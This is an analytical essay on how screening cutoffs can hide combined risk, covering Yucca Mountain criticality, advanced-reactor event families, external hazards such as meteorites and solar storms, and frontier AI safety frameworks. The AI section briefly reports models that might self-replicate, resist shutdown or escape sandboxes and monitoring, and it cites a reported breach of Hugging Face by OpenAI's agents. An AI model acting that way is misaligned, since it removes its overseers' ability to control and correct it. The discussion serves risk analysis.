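Earthquakes mattered far more. For packages holding DOE's own spent fuel, DOE put the chance of damage from ground motion at 0.24. The chance that somebody had put the wrong neutron absorber in a given package was 1.25 × 10⁻⁷, and 1,223 packages depended on absorber plates:

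0.24 × 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ × 1,223 ≈ 3.7 × 10⁻⁵

This one contribution makes up most of the total for commercial fuel and DOE's own fuel. It is a little over a third of the cutoff, so DOE excluded criticality as too improbable. DOE analysed naval fuel inside its packages separately.

If DOE had compared each package with the cutoff separately, the result would have looked much safer. The chance for a single package is about 3 × 10⁻⁸, more than 3,000 times below the cutoff, while the combined chance for all 1,223 packages is only 2.7 times below it. If absorber mistakes were three times as common as DOE assumed, the combined estimate would exceed the cutoff, but the estimate for each package would still be far below it.

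DOE had reasons to think the true figure was lower. It assumed that any damage to a package's outer barrier would also break the canister inside, and that water would then fill the canister. In a more detailed calculation, the chance of damage was about 0.08 rather than 0.24, which would reduce the earthquake contribution to about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. Some of the 1,223 packages also didn't need absorber plates.

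An earlier step in the method could have left out many small contributions. DOE let analysts stop studying an arrangement of damaged waste if its probability was 10⁻⁶ or less over 10,000 years, which is 100 times below the cutoff. It reasoned that no single arrangement that unlikely could add much to the total. But 100 arrangements just below that level could add up to about 10⁻⁴, the cutoff itself, so a reviewer would need to know how many the analysts had dropped.

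### Omissions the class rule allows

Broad event definitions indirectly limit the total probability that can be excluded, because they leave fewer events to exclude. The regulation doesn't cap the number of event classes, but even 100 excluded classes, each with a probability just under 10⁻⁴ over 10,000 years, would add up to less than 1%. An analyst would also struggle to find that many distinct natural causes.

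Omissions accumulate more easily under the consequence test. DOE could exclude an item that had no significant effect on people's radiation exposure or on the release of radioactive material, and it applied this test to individual items. If 20 processes would each raise the expected dose by 2%, an analyst might reasonably call each one insignificant, although together they would raise the dose by 40%.

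Whether an effect is significant also depends on the rest of the assessment. Rechard and colleagues observe that a hazard excluded from an early version may be included in a later one, as earthquakes were at Yucca Mountain. In 2000, DOE excluded damage to the waste packages from ground motion because it expected little effect on the dose. By 2008, the assessment included a separate scenario class for earthquakes. Defining events broadly couldn't have prevented the earlier omission, because DOE based it on an estimate of consequences that later changed.

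### Families of accidents at advanced reactors

Reactor designers face the same question about grouping, but they must also meet limits on total risk. In 2019 the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the US industry's trade association, published guidance, NEI 18-04, for reactors not cooled by ordinary water. The NRC endorsed it in 2020 as one acceptable way to choose the accidents that a licence application must analyse.

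Under NEI 18-04, designers sort accident sequences into event sequence families. The sequences in a family begin in a similar way, with the plant in a similar operating state. They also pose similar challenges to the plant's safety functions, draw similar responses from its equipment and barriers, and have similar outcomes. A family can contain one or more sequences, and its frequency is the sum of their frequencies.

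The designer then compares each family with a frequency-consequence target. Like Farmer's line, the target requires larger releases to be rarer, but each point on the chart is a family instead of a single accident. The target dose at the site boundary is 25 rem (a unit of radiation dose) for a family with a frequency of 10⁻⁴ per plant-year, and 750 rem at 5 × 10⁻⁷. NEI intended the target as a guide to which accidents deserve attention, so being slightly above or below it doesn't determine whether a design is safe.

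The lower frequency bound for these families is 5 × 10⁻⁷ per plant-year. Designers keep rarer families in the PRA and check whether any would suddenly produce a much larger release, but they don't normally select them as licensing events.

Counting per plant also prevents an accident's frequency from being divided among reactors. If a plant has ten reactors, each with a 10⁻⁷ chance per year of the same accident, the plant's frequency is 10⁻⁶ per year. That is twice the lower bound, even though each reactor alone is well below it.

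### One leak described a thousand ways

Suppose coolant leaks at a plant occur 3 × 10⁻⁴ times a year and would cause a dose of 25 rem at the site boundary. The leaks differ in which pipe is leaking, how quickly the operators respond and which valve closes first, but the plant's response and the release are much the same.

| How the designer lists the leaks | Frequency of each entry, per year | Result |
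|---|---|---|
| One family | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | Three times the target frequency for 25 rem |
| Ten separate sequences | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | All meet the target |
| 1,000 separate sequences | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | All fall below the lower frequency bound |

Grouping the leaks forces the designer to deal with the first result. If the designer gets the grouping wrong, the limits on risk summed over all families may still reveal the problem. NEI 18-04 has three:

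- Releases that exceed 0.1 rem at the site boundary should have a total frequency of no more than one per plant-year.
- The average person within a mile of the site boundary should have a risk of early death from accidents of no more than 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year.
- The average person within ten miles should have a risk of fatal cancer from accidents of no more than 2 × 10⁻⁶ a year.

If each leak gave the average person within ten miles a 0.1% chance of fatal cancer, all the leaks together would add 3 × 10⁻⁷ a year to that person's risk, whether the designer listed them as one family or as 1,000 sequences. That is 15% of the cancer limit, so the plant would pass unless other accidents used up the rest. The summed limits would not show that these leaks exceed the target.

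If the designer made the same mistake for ten groups of leaks like this one, they would add 3 × 10⁻⁶ a year to the cancer risk and exceed the cancer limit. That limit can also be exceeded when events are grouped correctly. Thirty families that really are separate, each with a frequency of 10⁻⁴ a year and the same dose and cancer risk, would all meet the target but together add 3 × 10⁻⁶ a year. Neither case would exceed the limit on releases above 0.1 rem, because the total frequency would be only 3 × 10⁻³ a year.

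If the designer dropped all 1,000 leak sequences because each was below 5 × 10⁻⁷ and then calculated the total from the rest, neither the target nor the summed limits would cover them. A designer therefore has to group sequences into families before applying the lower bound, or keep the rare sequences in the sum.

### Draft guidance and Part 53

The NRC has also drafted guidance for designers who don't use NEI 18-04. Under an early draft, *Technology-Inclusive Identification of Licensing Events for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, designers group initiating events by characteristics such as the plant's response, the systems needed to control the event and the time available. They then group the resulting sequences by frequency or by type and assign every sequence to a category, without eliminating any.

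Designers next choose one or more limiting cases from each group to represent the greatest challenge to safety equipment. This protects against fine division only if the limiting case is assigned the frequency of the whole group. In the leak example, a designer who analysed the worst of the 1,000 sequences but gave it a frequency of 3 × 10⁻⁷ would get the right dose but a frequency 1,000 times too low.

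NRC staff also wanted designers to start their search for initiating events from "a blank sheet of paper" and then compare the results with existing lists. They worried that people who start from a list tend to ask which entries apply instead of what is missing. Fischhoff and colleagues' fault-tree experiments support that concern.

In October 2024 the NRC issued a revised draft regulatory guide, *Technology-Inclusive Identification of Licensing Events for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, for public comment. It accompanied the agency's proposal for 10 CFR Part 53, a new set of licensing rules for reactors of any type. Under the proposed section 53.240, designers would have to analyse events ranging from those they expect during a plant's life to very unlikely sequences, including equipment failures, human errors, hazards within the plant and external hazards. This requirement concerns the range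 of events, so a designer could meet it and still divide them too finely.

### Judging what counts as one event

Two careful analysts can disagree about which events belong in the same family. Suppose leaks in a reactor's primary and backup cooling loops each occur 6 × 10⁻⁵ times a year and would each cause a dose of 25 rem. If one analyst treats them as a single family, its frequency is 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ a year, which exceeds the target. If the other decides that the plant's responses differ enough to make two families, both meet the target. A reviewer has to know the plant well to decide who is right. The total risk is the same either way, so a limit on total risk avoids the disagreement.

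Adding up risks requires a probability for each one, and sometimes no one has a reliable figure. When DOE considered criticality after magma had entered the repository, it thought calculated probabilities would be of limited value because the waste could melt, shift and corrode in so many ways. It gave no figure, and argued instead that the intrusion was 1,400 times less likely than earthquake damage to the packages holding DOE fuel, so any contribution to the total would be negligible.

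DOE could have made a rough estimate. Its analysis found that packages would stay below criticality after an intrusion if workers had loaded them correctly. Based on DOE's own error rates, the chance that at least one of the roughly 8,700 packages it considered had the wrong fuel or absorber was about 0.18%. Multiplying that by the chance of an intrusion gives about 3 × 10⁻⁷ over 10,000 years, less than 1% of the earthquake contribution. This supports DOE's conclusion only if its analysis of correctly loaded packages was right, and DOE found that part the hardest to express as a probability.

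## External hazards and cutoffs tied to a plant's total risk, 2009 to 2026

External hazards to a nuclear plant include floods, aircraft crashes and solar storms. Analysts drop many such hazards without modelling them in detail. Under American guidance, they test each hazard separately and use a lower cutoff for reactors with a very low calculated risk. In 2026, engineers at the reactor designer Westinghouse argued that the lower cutoff wastes effort on events as unlikely as meteorite strikes.

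### Testing one hazard at a time

Regulatory Guide 1.200, in which the NRC endorses the 2009 ASME/ANS standard, gives three ways to drop an external hazard. The analyst can show that the hazard meets the criteria in the Standard Review Plan, the manual NRC staff use for safety reviews. Otherwise, the analyst needs a demonstrably pessimistic calculation with one of these results:

- The hazard contributes less than 10⁻⁶ a year to CDF.
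- The hazard event used in the plant's design has a mean frequency below 10⁻⁵ a year and a CCDP below 0.1.

A hazard can pass the design-basis test and still exceed the other test's limit on CDF, even though the design-basis test's two limits, 10⁻⁵ a year and 0.1, multiply to the same 10⁻⁶ a year. The design-basis test uses the chance of core damage in an event of one particular size, and larger events can be much worse. Suppose engineers designed a plant for a river level that floods reach or exceed 9 × 10⁻⁶ times a year, and a flood that just reached this level would have a 5% chance of damaging the core. The hazard passes the design-basis test. But if a third of the floods that reach or exceed this level were high enough to make core damage certain, they would add 3 × 10⁻⁶ a year to CDF, three times the other test's limit.

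Neither test limits the combined risk of all the hazards an analyst drops. The Nuclear Energy Agency notes that a 2015 EPRI guide lists 68 external hazards. If all 68 were just below 10⁻⁶ a year, they would add up to nearly 7 × 10⁻⁵. No real plant would come close to that, because many hazards are negligible at any one site, such as tsunamis at a site far inland. But even ten hazards at 3 × 10⁻⁷ a year each would add 3 × 10⁻⁶, or 30% of an internal-events CDF of 10⁻⁵.

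Under the NRC's guide, analysts who screen out a fire compartment by its estimated CDF still add that estimate to the plant's total fire risk. The guide's instructions for screening external hazards don't include this step.

According to the foreword of ASME's *Standard for Level 1/Large Early Release Frequency Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024), the standard's 2022 edition merged the screening criteria into a single set, and the 2024 edition made only minimal editorial changes. The merger could have extended the fire section's check on the total to external hazards, but the foreword doesn't mention a limit on the total.

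### Cutoffs set as a percentage

In 2016 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published criteria that compare a hazard with the plant's total risk from internal events. As the Nuclear Energy Agency describes them, the analyst multiplies the frequency of the design-basis hazard by its CCDP and can drop the hazard if the result is less than α% of the plant's internal-events CDF. The IAEA did not specify a value for α.

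Another IAEA criterion uses the large early release frequency (LERF). The analyst makes a pessimistic estimate of the hazard's LERF over its full range of severity and compares it with α% of the LERF from internal events. Covering the full range avoids the problem with the flood, because the estimate has to include floods that overwhelm the plant.

The IAEA set the limit for correlated hazards, where one causes another or they tend to occur together, at 10% of the internal-events large early release frequency (LERF). The Nuclear Energy Agency points out that the IAEA gave no technical basis for this figure. The limit also applies to each group of correlated hazards separately, so ten groups just below it would together almost equal the plant's internal-events LERF.

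### A thousandfold range of cutoffs

The Nuclear Energy Agency's 2019 survey collected cutoffs from several countries and from ASAMPSA_E, a European research project on extending PRAs. These are some of the values for dropping a hazard from a risk assessment:

| Guidance | Cutoff, per year | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2013 PRA standard | 10⁻⁶ | CDF |
| Canada, 2017 PRA standard | 10⁻⁷ | Frequency of large releases |
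| ASAMPSA_E, 2016 | 10⁻⁷, or 1% of the plant's total if that is lower | Frequency of fuel damage |
| Switzerland, 2009 guideline | 10⁻⁹ | Frequency of core or fuel damage |

A hazard that contributes 10⁻⁸ a year to CDF would be one hundredth of the American cutoff and ten times the Swiss one. The cutoffs vary partly because some apply to large releases, which are rarer than core damage. But the American and Swiss cutoffs both apply to core damage and still differ by a factor of 1,000.

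Many of the documents give no reason for their numerical cutoffs, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency. Without one, an analyst can't tell whether a cutoff suits a new type of plant. A cutoff of 10⁻⁶ might be acceptable because an accident at that frequency would be rare enough for the public to tolerate, or because 10⁻⁶ is small compared with the other risks at an older reactor. Only the first reason would apply equally to a reactor with a total CDF of 10⁻⁶.

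The survey also found that guidance rarely deals with uncertainty. Many documents give a cutoff without specifying whether to compare it with the mean, the median or an upper estimate. If a hazard has a median frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year and a mean of 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, a cutoff of 10⁻⁶ would screen it out only if the analyst used the median. The American criteria specify means, but Finland and Germany use medians when they choose the earthquake a plant must withstand.

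Estimates of other risks to a plant can be as uncertain as those for external hazards. The Nuclear Energy Agency cites an estimate for small leaks of reactor coolant whose 5th and 95th percentiles are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³ a year. Large uncertainty is therefore a poor reason to leave external hazards out of a plant's total risk, though it is a good reason to specify which estimate the analyst should use.

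### Hazards that return after analysts drop them

Earthquake damage at the proposed Yucca Mountain repository is a documented case of a dropped hazard that later became important. Analysts left it out in 2000 but had included it by 2008. A stricter frequency cutoff would not have kept it in, because they had dropped it on the grounds that its expected consequences were small.

The 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan is a less exact example. The Nuclear Energy Agency attributes it to a combination of external hazards that far exceeded what the plant's owner and the regulator had expected. This is evidence that people can badly underestimate a hazard, but not that the owner or regulator had compared these hazards with a cutoff and dropped them.

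A hazard can also be screened out on its own and still matter when something else goes wrong. Choi, Itoi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Standardizing Probabilistic Risk Assessment Procedures for Combined External Hazards*, give the example of a chemical release near a plant, which may not threaten the reactor by itself but could keep operators from working or reaching the site during another hazard.

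Hazards can combine in many ways, and even independent ones can coincide more often than a cutoff allows. Suppose two independent kinds of severe weather each occur once a century on average and last a week. They would overlap about 4 × 10⁻⁶ times a year. The overlap would pass an American-style cutoff of 10⁻⁶ per year on core damage frequency only if the probability of core damage, given an overlap, were below about 0.26.

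To build a screening matrix for Japanese sites, Choi and colleagues first examined hazards individually, but kept some that might matter only in combination. They then sorted 25 hazards into 16 groups, which reduced the possible pairs from 300 to 120. If an analyst dropped all 120 pairs at just under 10⁻⁷ a year each, they could still add up to nearly 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ a year.

### Lowering the cutoff for a safer plant

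A fixed cutoff becomes less useful as reactors become safer. Fiely, Gaussa and colleagues (2026), in *Screening of Other External Hazards in Generation III+ and Generation IV*, a Westinghouse paper on newer reactors, give these CDF figures for the company's AP1000:

| Hazard group | CDF, per year |
|---|---|
| Internal events | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Floods | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Fires | 7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Earthquakes (an allowance called a "seismic penalty") | 9 × 10⁻⁷ |
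| Total | 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ |

A single hazard just below 10⁻⁶ a year would be two and a half times the AP1000's internal-events CDF, and three would exceed the table's total. At a plant with a total CDF below 10⁻⁶ a year, one screened-out hazard could exceed all the risk in the model.

For new designs with substantially lower risk, such as an internal-events CDF below 10⁻⁶, the NRC therefore wants analysts to adjust the cutoff according to the plant's baseline risk. Regulatory Guide 1.200 gives no formula or percentage for the adjustment.

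Fiely and colleagues infer a cutoff of 1% from the NRC's rules on licence changes. Those rules use a total CDF of 10⁻⁴ a year as a guideline, and the ordinary cutoff of 10⁻⁶ is 1% of that. For a plant with an internal-events CDF of about 10⁻⁶, the 1% cutoff is 10⁻⁸.

This reading is reasonable, but other percentages would also fit the NRC's wording. For the AP1000, 1% of internal-events CDF would be 4 × 10⁻⁹, even stricter than the paper's cutoff. If an analyst used 10%, as the fire method does for its cap on the sum, the cutoff would be 4 × 10⁻⁸. Whether some of the paper's examples pass depends on which of these two percentages is used.

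### Solar storms and the end of the record

A solar storm can induce electric currents in long transmission lines and cut off a plant's outside power. Fiely and colleagues divide these storms into three groups by strength, treat the weak ones as harmless, and estimate the risk from the other two groups.

They estimate that storms stronger than one in March 1989 occur about 0.02 times a year, or once every 50 years. If such a storm cuts off the power, the chance of core damage at a newer plant is about one in a million or less:

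0.02 × 10⁻⁶ = 2 × 10⁻⁸ per year

For storms beyond anything on record, they use a standard formula that adds half an event to the number observed. With no such storm in 400 years of observations, the frequency is 0.5 ÷ 400, or 1.25 × 10⁻³ a year. Multiplying by the same CCDP of one in a million gives 1.25 × 10⁻⁹ a year. The two groups total about 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ a year, about twice the cutoff of 10⁻⁸.

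The estimate for the strongest storms may be too low. Fiely and colleagues assume that these storms would also damage the plant's instruments and controls, but they use the CCDP for a simple loss of power. If losing the controls made core damage ten times more likely, these storms alone would contribute 1.25 × 10⁻⁸ a year, which exceeds the cutoff.

A historical record can't support much lower frequencies. By the same formula, an analyst would need 50 million years without an event to get an estimate as low as 10⁻⁸ a year. A hazard that would certainly damage the core would need a record that long to pass the cutoff on observation alone. Fiely and colleagues conclude that refining such estimates requires a model of the physical process.

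Physical limits can sometimes bound the size of a hazard when historical records can't. For example, the Nuclear Energy Agency suggests using atmospheric conditions to find the greatest possible rainfall, or the height of dykes to work out how high a river can rise. The analyst still has to consider that a dyke might fail. For many other hazards, nobody knows the maximum well enough to use it in place of a frequency estimate.

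### Meteorites, one size at a time

Meteorites show how a hazard can fail a cutoff as a whole when nearly all its parts would pass. Fiely and colleagues start with a formula for the yearly number of objects larger than L kilometres that hit the Earth:

1.8368 × 10⁻⁶ × L⁻²·³⁵⁴

The analysis divides objects into 17 size classes and uses an impact simulator to find how far from each impact the wind would reach 100 miles per hour. It assumes that a plant within this radius would be damaged. The chance that an impact somewhere on Earth affects a particular site is the area of the damage circle divided by Earth's surface area.

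For objects 25 to 50 metres across, the radius is 24 km and the area about 1,810 square kilometres. The Earth's surface covers 510 million square kilometres, and such objects strike 8.73 × 10⁻³ times a year:

8.73 × 10⁻³ × 1,810 ÷ 510,000,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10⁻⁸ per year

The table below combines ten of the 17 classes in one row.

| Diameter | Impacts anywhere on Earth, per year | Radius of damage | Damaging impacts at one site, per year |
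|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,500 m | 7.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1,350 km | 7.9 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 200 to 1,500 m (ten classes) | 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 80 to 400 km | 6.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 100 to 200 m | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 50 km | 5.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 75 to 100 m | 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 26 km | 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 50 to 75 m | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 22 km | 3.9 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 25 to 50 m | 8.7 × 10⁻³ | 24 km | 3.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10 to 25 m | 8.3 × 10⁻² | 1 km | 5.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 3 to 10 m | 1.5 | 1 km | 9.3 × 10⁻⁹ |

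Sixteen of the 17 classes are below the cutoff of 10⁻⁸ a year, but together they add up to about 3.5 × 10⁻⁸. Adding the 25-to-50-metre class brings the total to 6.6 × 10⁻⁸. The paper gives the total as 6.15 × 10⁻⁸, which doesn't match the sum of its entries, but either figure is more than six times the cutoff.

Fiely and colleagues use size classes because a larger object does damage over a wider area, then add the results and compare the total with the cutoff. An analyst who compared each class with the cutoff separately would drop sixteen of them. Dividing the remaining class into four equally likely parts would reduce each to about 7.8 × 10⁻⁹, and the assessment would then omit the whole hazard.

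The total is sensitive to a few assumptions. Almost half of it comes from the 25-to-50-metre class, whose contribution depends on the square of the damage radius, so halving that radius to 12 km would cut the total to about 4.3 × 10⁻⁸. According to the paper, newer plants can probably withstand winds above 100 miles per hour, but the estimate also leaves out falling satellites and tsunamis from impacts at sea.

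The largest objects could raise the total much further. The calculation gives them a limited damage radius, although the authors note that an object over 1,500 metres could cause a global catastrophe. If every impact of that size counted as damage to the plant, the class would contribute its full frequency of 7.1 × 10⁻⁷ a year, which is more than the AP1000's internal-events CDF.

At an older reactor, the analyst could drop meteorites after the rough calculation, because the total of 6.6 × 10⁻⁸ is about one-fifteenth of the ordinary cutoff of 10⁻⁶.

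### Westinghouse's proposals

Fiely and colleagues offer three possible changes, in no order of preference.

One option is to base the cutoff on the plant's risk from all hazards instead of internal events alone. For the AP1000, a cutoff of 1% of the total would be about 2 × 10⁻⁸ a year. This resembles the ASAMPSA_E rule, which uses 1% of the total for plants with a low enough risk. It also suits a newer reactor, because internal events account for less than a fifth of the AP1000's total.

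But the change would not solve the problems in the paper. The solar-storm estimate of 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ would still be slightly above the new cutoff, and the meteorite estimate would be more than three times the cutoff. The baseline would also depend on how carefully analysts had studied the other hazards. If a better earthquake study reduced the seismic allowance from 9 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁷, the total would fall to 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ and the cutoff to 1.4 × 10⁻⁸. The authors want to exempt the baseline from routine PRA updates to avoid such frequent changes.

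Another proposal is to stop refining frequency estimates for events that are certain to damage the core whatever the design. The argument is that engineers can't use such estimates to improve the plant, and that the event itself would probably harm nearby people more than the reactor would. The proposal cites the NRC's goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's risk of accidental death.

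This argument has some numerical support. The guidance for advanced reactors limits the average risk of early death within a mile of the site to 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year. Even if every damaging meteorite impact caused a reactor accident that killed the average neighbour, the total risk would be 6.6 × 10⁻⁸ a year, or 13% of that limit.

But an event can destroy a plant without devastating the surrounding area. In the paper's calculation, a meteorite 3 to 10 metres across has a damage radius of 1 km. If it hit the reactor, most people in the region would survive the impact and could then be exposed to a radioactive release. Even a design that can't prevent core damage may affect how much radioactive material escapes, so the estimate could help engineers and emergency planners.

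The narrowest proposal avoids this difficulty by excluding only events that would certainly damage the core and also devastate an area much larger than the plant, such as an impact by an object more than 1,500 metres across. Based on past peer reviews, Fiely and colleagues think current rules may already allow this, but they want explicit guidance.

This is the easiest of the three to defend, because a reactor accident would add little to the harm from a global catastrophe. It would also avoid having to decide whether to count the full 7.1 × 10⁻⁷ a year. But with the paper's limited damage radius, the class makes up only 12% of the meteorite total, and removing it leaves 5.8 × 10⁻⁸ a year, still well above either cutoff.

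The paper would also apply the exclusion to a plant within 60 miles of a volcanic super-eruption, which would be expected to destroy the area. It gives a frequency of 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ a year for Yellowstone but calls the figure questionable because the data are so limited. Between 60 and 500 miles away, core damage would be possible but not certain. Screening out the eruption at that range would require a CCDP below about 0.7 under the ordinary cutoff, or below about 0.007 under the stricter one. The distances come from a newspaper article, which is weak support for deciding whether to drop a hazard or analyse it.

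The Nuclear Energy Agency had raised a related idea in 2019. It said that risk assessments already leave out pandemics and armed conflicts, which are far more frequent than 10⁻⁷ a year, so including much rarer events could distort the picture. This is a reasonable objection to spending months analysing meteorite strikes. But it could equally be a reason to examine the more frequent hazards that were left out, and it doesn't show that the combined risk from the rare events is small.

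### Whether the extra work is worthwhile

The same meteorites threaten old and new plants, so it seems odd that only the safer plant has to study them. The Nuclear Energy Agency had already warned that a cutoff tied to plant risk could lead two plants to treat the same hazard differently. Such a difference is hard to justify if the purpose of screening is to protect the public from any hazard above a certain risk.

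A relative cutoff makes more sense if the purpose is a reasonably complete estimate. The meteorite total is less than 0.1% of an older plant's core damage frequency (CDF) of 10⁻⁴ a year, but it is 3% of the AP1000's all-hazards CDF and 16% of its internal-events CDF. Omitting it would make a negligible difference to the older plant's estimate but could affect a comparison between two new designs.

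Fiely and colleagues argue that adding remote hazards probably wouldn't change which equipment matters most, because the plant would respond much as it does to hazards already in the model. That is plausible for a solar storm that only cuts off outside power, but less convincing for one that also damages digital controls. They also don't estimate how many hours of work the stricter cutoff adds, which makes the effort hard to compare with the benefit.

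All five authors work for Westinghouse, which would benefit from a less demanding assessment of its reactors. Others can check their calculations, and they test whole hazards even where testing the parts separately would have given a more favourable result. Their connection to Westinghouse matters more for the claim that the extra work has no measurable safety benefit, because the examples don't establish that claim.

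A cap on the combined risk of omitted hazards could save much of the work without raising the limit on the total risk analysts may omit. Suppose the NRC let an AP1000 owner drop external hazards with a combined CDF of up to 10% of the all-hazards total, or 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ a year. The rough estimates for solar storms and meteorites add up to 8.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the owner could drop both without refining the estimates. That would leave about 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ for everything else. At a site exposed to a Yellowstone super-eruption, the owner could drop that hazard as well only by showing that an eruption would have less than about a 10% chance of causing core damage, and that no other omitted hazard would use the remaining allowance.

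## AI risk judged one category at a time, 2023 to 2026

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks that explain how they will look for catastrophic risks and when they will act on them. Anthropic and OpenAI began the practice in 2023. Developers usually divide risk into domains, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, set a capability threshold in each, and test new models against each threshold separately. A threshold works like a nuclear analyst's cutoff, because a model below it needs no special safeguards in that domain.

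### A threshold for each danger

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It has three "Tracked Categories", each with two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it would significantly increase an existing danger, for instance by helping someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. It reaches Critical if it could create a new kind of danger. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model, and for a Critical model it must also have them during development.

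Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In April 2026 Google added lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but less than severe. The two companies divide up the same dangers differently:

| Danger | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Two thresholds | One critical and one tracked level, which also cover nuclear and radiological weapons |
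| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Under research, no threshold | Covered by the levels above |
| Cyber attack | Two thresholds | One critical level |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Outside the framework | One critical level, labelled exploratory |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Two thresholds | Two critical levels |
| AI that evades human oversight | Under research, no threshold | One tracked level |

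In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and therefore needed stronger safeguards. The rules may soon change, since Constantin (2026) had reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising its safety framework.

### Dangers without a threshold

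OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" and "instantaneous or irremediable". "Net new" means that nobody could have caused the harm in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost without frontier AI. The last criterion means that people would feel the harm immediately or have no feasible way to put it right.

OpenAI removed persuasion risks from its Preparedness Framework in 2025 because they "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It now handles them through its usage policies and investigations of misuse. Nuclear and radiological risks became a "Research Category", which OpenAI studies without setting a threshold, partly because much of the necessary information is classified. A large danger can therefore lack a threshold because it is hard to measure.

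The 2025 revision also split "Model Autonomy", which OpenAI had tracked as a single category, into three. OpenAI still tracks self-improvement, but it moved the other two to Research Categories, one for models that act alone over long periods and one for models that copy themselves and resist shutdown. OpenAI said that the risks are distinct, need different tests, and in two cases lack a mature account of how the harm would happen. Those reasons are sensible, but the two Research Categories lost the thresholds that had applied to Model Autonomy.

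The severity criterion can exclude many smaller harms that add up to a severe one. If ten unrelated kinds of AI-assisted attack each killed 500 people, none would count as severe, although together they would kill 5,000. OpenAI has other safety measures for lesser harms, but no threshold in the framework applies to the total from those harms.

Google bases its critical levels on the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm, so a minor path may have no level of its own. Anthropic came closer to a rule about everything it left out. In its policy of March 2025, since replaced, it promised a compelling case that no threat model it wasn't evaluating "represents a substantial amount of risk". (A threat model is a description of who or what could cause harm, and how.)

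In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that Anthropic should have made this case for all the unevaluated threat models together. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about advanced AI, published the essay as the authors' own view. The two versions of the promise can differ greatly. If Anthropic had left out 30 threat models, each with a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, it could have called each one insubstantial while omitting a combined risk of up to 3%.

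Collman and colleagues give extreme persuasion as an example of a bad omission, which Anthropic left out as "not yet sufficiently understood to include in our current commitments". They would accept the omission if the risk had been put below a stated percentage, but not understanding a risk is no evidence that it is small.

### No limit on the total

OpenAI's rules for judging safeguards and Google's rules for accepting risk set no limit on combined risk across domains. Google accepts a model that is below every capability level. If a model reaches one, the required safeguards must make the risk acceptable "relative just to the specific" level. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, considers whether safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk associated with each threshold.

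With so few domains, the total risk across them can't be many times larger than the largest single risk. Suppose each of Google's four domains had a threshold equivalent to a 0.5% yearly chance of severe harm. A model just below all four would have a total risk of at most 2%, or four times the threshold. That matters, but an analyst who screens out 200 reactor scenarios can omit up to 200 times the threshold used for each one. Risks can accumulate more among the scenarios inside each domain, among the dangers with no threshold, and across successive models.

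Capabilities in two domains can also be more dangerous together than either is alone. In 2025 OpenAI warned that a model with strong hacking skills and the ability to act alone for long periods might get past the company's sandboxes and monitoring. OpenAI could then lose its ability to track and reduce every other risk. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents breached another AI company, Hugging Face. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI concluded that it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone, and described how it now judges whether all the protections at each stage of development are sufficient together. This test is broader than one for each domain, but several moderate risks can still add up even when the protection against each danger is adequate.

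A developer can't limit its total risk without first deciding how much risk it will accept. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) from the risk-management organisation SaferAI looked for statements of how much risk is acceptable in the frameworks of 12 companies. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

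Every company scored below 25% on the part of the assessment covering risk tolerance, the greatest risk a company will accept, stated as a probability and severity of harm. Their thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any condition an outsider could measure. Most companies also scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practices found among the 12. It would get 75% for governance but only 28% for risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting a risk tolerance. Companies could therefore greatly improve their governance by copying each other, but copying would help them much less with measuring risk. The team suggests that some of the necessary methods may not exist yet.

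These scores measure written commitments, not what companies do. The criteria come from a risk-management scheme that one of the study's authors, Siméon Campos, had helped develop, so a low score partly reflects how a company's approach differs from that scheme. The finding on risk tolerance is more robust, because anyone can check whether a framework states a maximum probability of harm.

### Europe's duty to judge overall risk

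On 10 July 2025 the European Commission released a code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission could begin enforcing the Act's rules for such models on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

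Under Commitment 4 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories decide whether a model's "systemic risks", broadly those that could cause large-scale harm, are acceptable. Measure 4.1 requires them to judge both each identified risk and "the overall systemic risk". They must explain and justify their method and include a safety margin. They may proceed with a model only if they find its risks acceptable, so a model could be rejected for its overall risk even if each individual risk was acceptable.

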